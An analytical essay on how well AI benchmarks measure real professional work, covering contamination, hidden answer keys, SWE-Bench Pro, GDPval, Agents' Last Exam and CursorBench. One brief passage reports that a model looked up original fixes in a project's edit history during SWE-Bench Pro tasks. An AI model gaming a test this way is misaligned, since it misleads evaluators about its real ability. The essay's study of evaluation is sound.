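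In a regression on all the recorded properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the size effect follows from the formula, because more questions make SE smaller and so lower the index. The age effect is modest. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old and 0.60 for those over five, and the trend wasn't statistically significant by itself.

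A test can be saturated on the day it first appears. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for the hardest problems they could devise whose answers weren't available anywhere. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Without web access it solved 46, as did Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so answers may have leaked, but memorization is unlikely to explain scores this high.

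The physicists' choice of problems also shows how tasks get left out of a test set. The organizers asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon, which ruled out results from ongoing research that the physicists wanted to publish. They also advised contributors to publish solutions to important open problems directly. Most of the collection consists of variations on published calculations. A score of 98% is therefore strong evidence of ability on calculations of that kind, but weaker evidence of ability on the problems the physicists kept for themselves.

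### New items against public ones

A more direct way to detect inflated scores is to give the same model public items and new hidden items of the same kind. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) does this for electrical engineering. It has 41 types of task, such as calculating fault currents or scheduling generators, and publishes one case of each. A program creates hidden cases by changing the numbers in the public ones. It uses a secret starting value (a seed), so anyone can read how it works without knowing which cases it will produce. It keeps a new case only if a reference program can solve it.

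Three AI agents attempted every public case and one new hidden case of each type, with these average scores:

| Agent | Public cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

Contamination would raise the public scores, but they were slightly lower than the hidden ones. One task is worth 2.4 points, though, so each agent's advantage on the hidden cases is about one task. Each agent ran only once, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference in either direction.

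The benchmark was also new, so the models had had little chance to train on its public cases. Trashchenkov argues that the generator will matter once models have trained on those cases. Running both sets again in a year or two would better test whether secrecy helps. Studies that rebuilt older test sets, described in the previous section, did find lower absolute scores on the new items.

Even then, hidden cases of this kind would detect only some forms of exposure. Like the renumbered MATH problems, they would catch a model that had memorized answers. But a model trained extensively on these 41 types of task would do well on both the public and hidden cases, so comparing its scores wouldn't show that it was weaker at other kinds of power engineering.

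### Who can see a hidden test

Evaluators often call a test private without explaining who has access to it. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult original mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept nearly all of it private to prevent contamination. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

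OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI later explained that its contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. Under the terms Epoch AI described in January 2025, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions, except for a planned holdout of about 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions.

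There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that promises not to train on the questions and answers can still use them to test as many versions of a model as it likes, see which kinds of problem each one fails, and release the version that does best. Developers without access to the problems don't have this advantage.

The holdout allows a partial check, because an unfair advantage should produce a lower score on the 50 withheld problems than on the other 250. But for a model that solves about half of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points in either direction, so a smaller advantage would be hard to detect. Epoch AI avoids the issue in a separate collection of unsolved problems, which have no solutions yet that could leak.

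Secrecy can also benefit developers when they can hide their own attempts. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key to protect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let developers test several private variants at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. The 27 Meta variants mentioned earlier were on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. In the same period, Cohere submitted four private variants, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

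The difference in the number of tries between developers matters as much as the total. In the previous section's 276-item example, the best of 27 independent variants scored about 6 points too high. The best of 4 would score only about 3 points too high, so two developers with equally capable models could appear up to 3 points apart because one had more tries. These points don't translate directly to Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on votes. Readers couldn't correct for this effect without knowing the number of tries, which developers didn't have to disclose.

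### Errors in a hidden answer key

Outsiders can find a mistake in a public answer key by comparing the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer. If the evaluator withholds the key and publishes only a total score, outsiders can't tell whether the model lost points because its answers were wrong or because the key was.

Mistakes in benchmark questions and reference answers are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-grade six benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose answers the physicists could read. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 98 of the 202 text-only questions in up to five attempts each. The physicists blamed 86 of those failures on defective questions or reference answers, 4 on the grader and 8 on the model. In one case the reference solution had the right formula but got the final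 arithmetic wrong.

CritPt, another of the six, has 70 research-level challenges with public questions and hidden answers. Its scoring service returns only a total score. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues couldn't inspect the official answers, so their experts solved 56 of the challenges themselves. The model's answers matched the experts' 82.6% of the time on the original questions. The experts also judged 21 of the 56 questions defective. After they repaired 19 and dropped 2, the score was 87.5%.

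The 14 challenges that the experts didn't review can't explain the difference. Even if the model had failed every one of them, its score on all 70 would have been 66%, about twice the official figure.

But it's unclear how much of the gap comes from errors in the official key. The official grader may have rejected correct answers written in a different form. Ansari and colleagues also let the model use software tools, and the official run may have had a different setup. Only one expert reviewed each challenge, so some of the new answers may be wrong too. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, and Anthropic's audit is consistent with that. With corrections to 31 problem statements, its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4%. The official score was almost certainly much too low, but only someone with the official key and the individual grades could say exactly why.

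Ansari and colleagues had a similar difficulty with PHYBench, which publishes solutions to only 100 of its 500 questions. They asked for the rest but didn't receive them. Among the 100, the automatic grader had rejected 40 correct answers, sometimes because the model wrote the same expression in a different algebraic form. The grader may well have rejected correct answers to the other 400 questions too, but outsiders can't check without the solutions.

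Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for scoring MATH marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference answers as correct. They could find and fix the error because the program and the answers were both public.

Like the methods in the previous section, CritPt's policy of returning only a total score protects the hidden test by limiting what a developer learns about each submission. The developer can't tell which answers were right, but this also prevents an honest developer from noticing errors in the answer key. An evaluator who restricts feedback in this way therefore has to check the key more thoroughly itself.

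TheoPhysEval's organizers could check apparent errors because they had the problems, the reference solutions, the agents' answers and access to the physicists who had written the problems. They first thought Astra had got several problems wrong besides the one it finally missed. When they consulted the contributors, the contributors found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right in every case. Each problem counted for 2 percentage points on the 50-problem test. If the contributors had submitted their solutions to a sealed scoring service, the published score would have been several points lower, and readers would have taken the difference for a weakness in the model.

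Checking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upward, because the review can raise a score but never lower it. If the model's answer matches a mistake in the key, the evaluator counts it as correct and has no reason to review it. Ansari and colleagues reviewed every challenge in their CritPt subset, but only the failures in Humanity's Last Exam and three other benchmarks. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

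Errors in an answer key distort scores more as models improve. If 10% of a hidden key is wrong and the model never makes the same mistakes, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 45% and a perfect one scores 90%, so the error grows from 5 points to 10. Readers may then conclude that progress is leveling off when in fact the best models have reached the highest score the key allows. Contamination raises scores instead, so a hidden test with a bad key may be no more accurate than a public test that models have partly memorized.

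Evaluators can use the models themselves to find suspicious items. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, all three agents gave the same correct answer to one hidden case about locating a network fault. The grader rejected it because a small error in the grading program had put part of the network on the wrong side of the fault. The benchmark's automatic checks missed the error because the reference solver relied on the same faulty code.

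However, agreement between models is only a reason to recheck a task. In the test of Colombian law described earlier, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Trashchenkov also found a storage-scheduling task that all three agents failed in the same way, although the task was sound. He notes that the method works less well on harder tests, where strong models fail more often because the tasks are difficult.

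Some designs let outsiders check more without revealing the test in advance. Trashchenkov publishes the grading code and the program that generates the cases, and keeps only the seeds private. Chandra and colleagues released their problems after the agents had attempted them, which lets others criticize the test but also lets later models train on it. Neither approach would work well for the bank's merger model, because its files would stay confidential after the test and no program could grade the result.

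## Tests built from professional and company work

A firm that won't publish its work may still sell or license some of it to an evaluator. Professionals can also recreate typical tasks with invented files, or supply real work from earlier jobs. Benchmarks have been built in each of these ways, and SWE-Bench Pro has the largest collection of purchased company code.

### Code bought from startups

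Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from open-source and private software. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems in three groups. The public set has 731 problems from 11 open-source projects. The held-out set has 858 problems from 12 other open-source projects, and Scale withholds these problems to check whether models have overfit to the public ones. The commercial set has 276 problems from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from early-stage startups. Scale can't legally release that code, so it publishes only the scores.

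As in SWE-bench Verified, each problem comes from a change that a project's programmers made, and hidden tests check the model's version. Scale left out trivial edits, and the reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files.

Programmers' notes on a change are often too brief for an outsider to follow, so people rewrote them as a problem statement and a list of requirements, adding function names where the tests depended on them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting tasks measure whether a model can make a well-specified change, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous request. One of the public instructions, reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), has 6,008 characters and names about 39 pieces of code, which is more detail than most managers put in a request.

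### Why models do worse on the private code

Models scored lower on the commercial set than on the public one when the benchmark launched in September 2025, and they still do. The launch scores below come from the benchmark's own results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The latest commercial scores come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and copied the scores from Scale's site in September 2026.

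| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (launch) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (launch) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (latest) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (latest) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark (latest) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (latest) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

The margin of error on each gap is about 5 points for the launch models and 6 or 7 for the later ones. Chance alone could explain the gaps for the two Claude models, but probably not the others. Scale hasn't published scores for current leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Opus 5.5, but there is no commercial score to compare it with.

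Comparing scores from different dates can produce much larger gaps that mean little. GPT-5's public score is now 41.8%, although the model and the tasks are the same as at launch. This is probably because Scale's later runs allow up to 250 turns with no spending limit, while some earlier runs had a spending limit and stopped at 50 turns. Morph's table compares the 41.8% with the old commercial score of 14.9%, a gap of 27 points. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reran the benchmark and found that switching to OpenAI's own coding software raised GPT-5.4's score by about 4 points and GPT-5's by 25.

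The popular explanation for the remaining gap is contamination. Scale chose open-source projects whose licenses should legally deter developers from training on the code, but licenses can't prevent it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites footnotes in which OpenAI, announcing GPT-5.5, acknowledged evidence of memorization on the public set, and Anthropic, announcing Opus 4.7, said its checks had flagged some of the problems.

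Models can also look up answers during the test. Morph describes a user's report that Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 100 tasks, by searching the project's edit history for the original fix. A model with internet access could also download the corrected code from GitHub, which would help only on public projects and so widen the gap without any memorization. CAIS blocked both shortcuts, and Opus 4.6 still scored 56.7%, above Scale's own figure, so its public score doesn't seem to depend on them.

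If memorization caused most of the gap, the gap should have grown as developers trained newer models on the published tasks. The average gap did rise, from 6.6 percentage points at launch to 10.2, but such gaps tend to widen as scores approach 50%, even if nothing else changes. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 1.5 times as high on the public set in both periods. That steady ratio is consistent with the private code being harder or less familiar from the start, although six models are weak evidence. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4's gap is three times that of Opus 4.6.

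Programming languages could account for some of the gap. Models generally do better on the benchmark's Go and Python tasks than on its JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, and startups often use JavaScript and TypeScript for web products. If a model solved 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, it would score 22.5% on an even mix but 18% on a set that is four-fifths JavaScript and TypeScript. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as Opus 4.1's gap at launch. Scale could test this by publishing its commercial scores by language, which wouldn't reveal any code.

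A model that did worse on the held-out set than on the public set would probably have benefited from seeing the public tasks. If it did equally well on both of these open-source sets but worse on the commercial one, the private code itself would be the more likely cause. Scale doesn't publish held-out results, so the gap can't be used to estimate contamination.

### Faults that outsiders can find only in the public set

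OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026 and stopped recommending it as a result. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken. According to The Decoder, one task's instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

If every broken task rejected correct solutions, the highest fair score would be about 70%. But the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks must therefore accept poor solutions, or models must be using details that the instructions leave out.

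*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let invited users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. OpenAI's engineers also judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the public set. Morph reports that in September 2026 Scale released a new public version with 642 validated tasks.

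Nobody outside Scale can audit the commercial tasks in this way. Scale made them by the same process, so they probably have similar faults, and tasks from startups with poorly maintained tests may have more. Overly strict tests would understate models' ability on private code, and lenient ones would overstate it. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard score, including those on private benchmarks, should come with a record of what reviewers checked and removed. Scale could report what share of its commercial tasks fail a review, without releasing any code.

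### Startups are not banks

Even a flawless commercial set would represent only a small part of private software. An early-stage startup's code is usually a few years old at most, and the people who wrote it may still work there, while a bank's systems can be decades old, used by many teams and scrutinized by regulators. Startups that agree to sell their code may also differ from those that refuse, since a company whose main advantage is its software has more to lose by selling it.

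Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses codebases from more established products, including an events app with more than 200,000 users and a finance app that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. The benchmark's requests are also shorter. In one task, a company is sending invoices without tax. The model has to work out which of several tax arrangements applies to each business on the platform, get rates from an outside service where needed, and report each sale once the customer has paid.

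On Real-SWE, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. Each model made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so the difference is four successes out of 80. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of it comes from not knowing whether those tasks are typical. If a model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the standard error of its score would be about 15 points. Real-SWE is closer to ordinary engineering work than SWE-Bench Pro, but ten tasks are far too few to rank models or estimate how well they do on company code in general.

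### GDPval and the missing steps of a job

Most office work has no tests that a program can run. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn representative pieces of their work into tasks, and published 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. A model must produce a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides.

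Experts in the same field then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better. They can therefore grade work that has no single right answer, such as the bank's merger model. But a grader who has only the finished spreadsheet may not notice that a $30 million savings estimate is too optimistic, and checking the estimate could take nearly as long as making it. Blind grading keeps experts from favoring human work, but they still can't know how a recommendation would turn out.

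Patwardhan and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best models' work was approaching professionals' in quality and improving at a roughly steady rate. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* has since tested models on the 220 public tasks, letting them browse the web and execute commands. The leaderboard compares the models' work with each other's and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. These ratings show which model produces better work, but not how often that work is as good as a professional's.

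GDPval tasks are easier than the jobs they come from in at least one respect, because someone has already gathered the relevant files and written a clear request. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results, so part of a model's score depends on work the task's author has already done. In a GDPval version of the merger task, the model might receive the supplier contracts and a list of overlapping plants, whereas the bank's analyst first has to learn that those documents matter and persuade someone to send them.

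Testing a single task also doesn't measure how errors build up. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the project about 60% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since colleagues often catch mistakes between steps. An isolated task can also be harder than the real job if the model has to guess something an employee could ask a manager. Overall, though, removing the surrounding steps probably makes the work easier, because much of a long project is deciding what to do next.

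Later benchmarks restore some of the searching. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts built 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each and wrote 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting. They estimated that a task would take a person 1.8 hours on average, so the tasks are still short. The experts could test tasks on leading models while writing them and revise any that were too easy. Like any benchmark that keeps the tasks models fail, it will understate their performance on typical work.

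Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) presents 50 tax assignments, also rebuilt by experts. The records are messier and include handwritten receipts and a work log showing crews in states the client hadn't mentioned. In one assignment, a client asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a valuable tax break, but she would lose it if the sale closed after August 2027. GPT-6 Astra overlooked that deadline in all five attempts, while Opus 5.5 identified it in all five.

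Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate on the tax benchmark, at 10.8%. An answer passes only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria, so one that meets 18 out of 20 fails. That may be the right standard for a tax return, but a 10.8% pass rate doesn't mean that the model gets only a tenth of the work right.

### Choosing a sample of the economy

A benchmark of professional work also needs a rule for which professions to include. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, started from the US government's classification of occupations, left out those whose main work isn't digital and grouped the rest into 55 fields. By their count, GDPval covers only 16 of these. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. Of the 1,490 tasks, 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 were still awaiting checks at publication in June 2026.

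Almost all grading in Agents' Last Exam is automatic, which limits the tasks it can include. The reviewers would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the two versions, but they would reject "design a game with monsters" because no program could test whether the result was good. The merger model's balance sheet would qualify, but its savings estimate wouldn't. The test therefore covers many occupations but leaves out much of the work in each that requires judgment.

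GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software had the best overall result in the paper, fully completing 24% of the public tasks and 22.7% of a subset chosen to cover every field. It completed none of the tasks in the hardest tier, where the average across the systems tested was below 1%. That average is a poor measure of performance on professional work as a whole, because the tier contains the tasks on which most systems fail completely. On the easiest tier, the same system fully completed 38% of the tasks but earned 65% of the available credit when partial completion counted.

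Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. In about three-quarters of them, the model misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach. They attribute these errors mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Firms keep much of that knowledge in their own files and procedures, so a model might do better at a company that supplied it.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject this kind of sampling. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth paying for. Their benchmark, released in November, covers 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, law and AI self-improvement. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist data companies helped build it.

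The best model scores 12% on GDPx, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and the older Fable 5 earned about 50 to 55% of the available credit in business and law. Scoring rules may explain part of the difference, but the choice of tasks must explain much of it, because GDPx tested newer models. Reports of AI's ability in finance could therefore differ widely depending on which test they cite.

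Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models rarely solve, so the low scores are partly by design. Low scores leave room to measure improvement at the frontier, but the test can't distinguish between models in a field where they all score zero or all score 100%. Opus 5.5 and Astra also lose points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI behave as intended) because their safety filters sometimes block the task.

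The right sample depends on the question. GDPx's fields matter more than insurance for forecasting whether AI will speed up its own development. A forecast of effects on employment needs the occupations that GDPx leaves out, and would also have to weight each occupation by how many people work in it. Agents' Last Exam includes every field on its list, but its average doesn't estimate the share of professional work that AI can do.

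### Real work with the secrets removed

OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors for work from past jobs, which avoids some of these problems because the files and the original requests are real. According to the internal document that Wired saw, the purpose was to measure how well models perform, but Outlook Business says the material was also for training.

Letting contractors decide what is confidential carries legal risk, and lawyers also warned that redaction can miss information embedded in code or structured data. A spreadsheet with no names may still contain a bank's valuation method in its formulas. Wired couldn't establish what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake AI use to limit their liability.

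Careful redaction may remove the hard part of the task. If a former analyst deleted the supplier contracts and the record of past acquisitions from the merger model, the remaining work would be mostly arithmetic. The analyst could invent replacements, but the result would resemble a GDPval task more than a real one. The most sensitive work would also change the most, or never reach OpenAI. If sensitive tasks tend to be harder, the selection formula from earlier implies that scores on this material will be too high. OpenAI's request for long, complex work has the opposite effect, and no published results show which effect is larger.

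### Competing with buyers of training data

AI developers also buy realistic tasks to train their models. Handshake AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI all supply them with training data made by skilled workers. If a task has an automatic grader, the same grader can score a finished model or reward a model during training. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that coding tasks like theirs can train models as well as test them.

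Developers can usually afford to pay more than evaluators. Suppose a startup's archive costs $200,000, in line with the six-figure sums mentioned earlier. Suppose also that it yields 15 good test tasks, about the average per company in SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set. An evaluator would pay more than $13,000 per task before preparing any of them, then publish the results for free. A developer could turn the same archive into hundreds of training exercises and earn the money back from customers. Some developers avoid buying archives by drawing tests from their own work, as the coding company Cursor does for CursorBench.

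An evaluator also needs exclusive access, which a developer may not. If a startup sells its code to Scale for testing and to a developer for training, the commercial set becomes contaminated, and a confidentiality clause in the second sale could keep Scale from finding out. To prevent this, the evaluator has to pay the startup for turning away other buyers. It would be cheaper to buy exclusive use of a task for a year or two and let the owner sell it for training afterward. Agents' Last Exam already does something similar by moving private tasks into its public set over time and replacing them.

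Many of the companies that make these benchmarks also profit from low scores. A score of 10.8% on tax work gives developers a reason to buy more tax data, which Surge AI sells. Scale and GDPx's data partners have a similar interest. These companies' results can still be accurate, and selling training data gives them access to experts whom few independent evaluators could afford. But they have an incentive to choose difficult tasks and strict passing thresholds, so their scores are better for tracking improvement than for judging how much ordinary work a model can do.

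Firms in the same industry can share the cost instead. Si2, a chip-design consortium, has a coalition of companies and universities that builds shared test problems and runs a public leaderboard. This reduces the temptation to wait for another firm to contribute. But members still have to show their problems to competitors, so they will probably withhold the ones closest to their current products.

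In the table below, "too high" means that the score probably overstates how well models do on comparable work inside firms generally.

| Source of tasks | Realism | Secrecy | Who selects | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial set | Real startup code with detailed, rewritten requests | Only scores are public | Scale AI, from startups willing to sell | Too high for large firms, though strict tests could offset this |
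| Real-SWE | Code from established products with brief requests | Codebases are private | Specific Labs and the firms that license code | Unclear with ten tasks |
| GDPval | Typical work with the context supplied | 220 tasks are public | Professionals working for OpenAI | Too high |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Rebuilt assignments with messy records | Tasks are available online | Surge AI's tax experts | Too low for routine work |
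| Agents' Last Exam | Completed projects with checkable results | About 10% of tasks are public | Outside experts and reviewers | Too low on the hardest tier, possibly too high where judgment matters |
| GDPx | Specialist tasks in 11 high-value fields | Scores by field are public | SemiAnalysis and 14 data companies | Too low for routine work |
| Contractor uploads | Real files without their confidential parts | No published results | Individual contractors, guided by OpenAI | Too high if redaction removes the hard part |

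## Scores from tests that companies keep to themselves

A company can also test models on its own work and publish only the scores. A bank has little reason to do this, but a company that sells AI tools can use good scores to attract customers. Cursor makes coding software that runs models from several major developers alongside its own Composer models. Its private test, CursorBench, is unusually well documented.

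### How CursorBench works

CursorBench uses requests that Cursor's engineers made to AI agents in their daily work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) summarizes how Cursor collects and grades the tasks, and Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the test runs:

1. An engineer asks an agent for a change and later submits the finished code.
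2. A tool named Cursor Blame traces the submitted code back to the request that produced it.
3. Staff clean up these pairs of requests and solutions but keep the requests short and vague.
4. The model receives the request and a copy of the codebase, and works in the same software that customers use.
5. An AI agent grades the result and can accept more than one solution. Cursor runs the whole set several times and averages the scores.

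In one of Cursor's test tasks, an engineer complains that a job ended with an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The model has to compare the code with production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool that lets the error from an earlier attempt persist. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with the engineer who runs Cursor's tests, describes another task that is just an error trace and the word "fix." The median request in Cursor's tests has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version.

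Because Cursor finds tasks by tracing submitted code back to requests, the test misses some of the agents' failures. If an agent does so badly that the engineer gives up or writes the code by hand, there is no agent-written code to trace. The test also misses jobs that engineers never give to agents. By the selection formula from earlier, both gaps probably make the scores too high as a measure of all the engineering work at Cursor. Cursor also chooses larger tasks for each version, which tends to lower the scores.

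### The March comparison with public benchmarks

Cursor built the test because public scores had stopped matching what developers experienced. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 73.3%, almost level with GPT-5 at 74.9%. In March 2026 Cursor published scores for ten models on CursorBench-3 and two public benchmarks. The scores for five of those models are shown below.

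| Model | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |

Across all ten models, scores span 27.9 points on CursorBench, 19.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 26.5 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. CursorBench therefore separates the models better than SWE-bench Multilingual but hardly better than Terminal-Bench, both of which are public.

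A wide spread is useful only if the models at the top are better for users. Cursor also published a chart comparing benchmark scores with measurements from people using its product, and concluded that CursorBench matched those measurements more closely than public benchmarks did. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, considers this the most important of Cursor's charts, because makers of public benchmarks usually have no product they can use for such a check.

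It's hard to judge how good the match is, though. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* gives numbers read from the chart and treats lower values of the user measure as better. That would mean Haiku 4.5 serves users better than GPT-5.4, the opposite of what Cursor was trying to show. This interpretation is probably wrong, but a table of values and a definition of the user measure would have prevented the confusion.

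### New tasks and a broken time series

Cursor refreshes CursorBench every two to three months. This keeps the tasks close to what engineers currently ask for and limits how long a leaked task can inflate scores. But it also makes scores from different versions impossible to compare directly. Version 4.0 added long jobs such as investigations and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), and scores fell sharply. These figures come from the leaderboards that Cursor published for the three latest versions:

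| Model and effort setting | 3.2 (July) | 4.0 (November) | 4.1 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, max | 70.5% | – | – |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Opus 5.5, max | – | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | – | – | 65.4% |

The best score fell by 13 points between the July board (version 3.2) and the November board (version 4.0), but the models that appear on both allow a rough correction for the change of version. Six models, most of them at five effort settings, give 26 pairs of scores. Scores fell by 25 points on average from version 3.2 to 4.0, with every drop between 21 and 29 points. With an average drop, Fable 5 would have scored about 46% on version 4.0. Opus 5.5 scored about 12 points higher than that, so the best score rose after the correction.

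Even Cursor's small revision from 4.0 to 4.1, which changed some problems and gave agents more time, affected the order of the models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort led Gemini 4 Argon at high effort by 2.6 points on the 4.0 board but trailed it by 2.1 points on 4.1.

Models tested on both versions of a benchmark can be used to convert old scores to new ones only if the new tasks are harder for all of them by a similar amount. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, revised its own benchmark in October and published both old and new scores in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's SWE-2 model fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. An analyst converting an old score would subtract about 9 points based on Opus 5.5, but about 26 based on SWE-2.

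Shared tasks would link the versions better. Suppose Cursor kept 50 old tasks in each new version, graded them by the same rules, and reported the score on them separately. If July's best model solved 60% of these anchor tasks and November's solved 75%, a change in the tasks couldn't explain the 15-point gain. If the two models got different results on a quarter of the anchor tasks, the gain would still have a margin of error of about 13 points, or about 7 with 200 anchors. The anchors would also have to include every kind of task in the old test, and Cursor would have to retire some at each revision, before developers tuned their models to them.

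Old tasks can be hard to keep running inside a company. *REAP* (2026) describes a system for building tests from coding sessions in a large company's shared codebase, and calls this difficulty the "time travel" problem. The agent relies on search services that index only the latest code, the company soon deletes the logs, and its policies may forbid running outdated code near live services. Anchor tasks therefore need a complete saved copy of the environment, including the search index.

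### Tests from AI developers' own work

AI developers report private tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two tests drawn from the company's own work. In one, the model gets an OpenAI codebase as it was before an employee changed it, and a description of the change to make. Hidden tests check the result. The other has 20 research and engineering problems that each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day.

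Those 20 problems are closer than any public benchmark to the work that would let AI speed up its own development. But OpenAI chose them because they had stumped its staff, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a model does on ordinary research. Each problem is also worth 5 points, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

Contamination is a particular risk when developers use their own tasks, because the same company holds the test and chooses the training data. Cursor, for example, described CursorBench in its March report as "completely avoiding train-set contamination." By July, it had added a notice that the training data for Grok 4.5 had unintentionally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor said that the effect on the score was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models. It could estimate the effect by checking whether Grok 4.5's lead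 over similar models was larger on tasks that predate the snapshot than on later ones.

Private tests also become saturated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The same month, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, which had covered an area of capability that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. Outsiders lose a series of scores each time a developer drops a saturated test, sensible as that is, and developers rarely run the old and new tests together for long enough to connect the two sets of scores.

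### Bias toward the vendor's own product

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a report on an open benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, objects to closed tests such as CursorBench. Outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks or rule out that the mix favors the vendor's own agent. They also can't tell whether the results apply to anyone other than the vendor's users.

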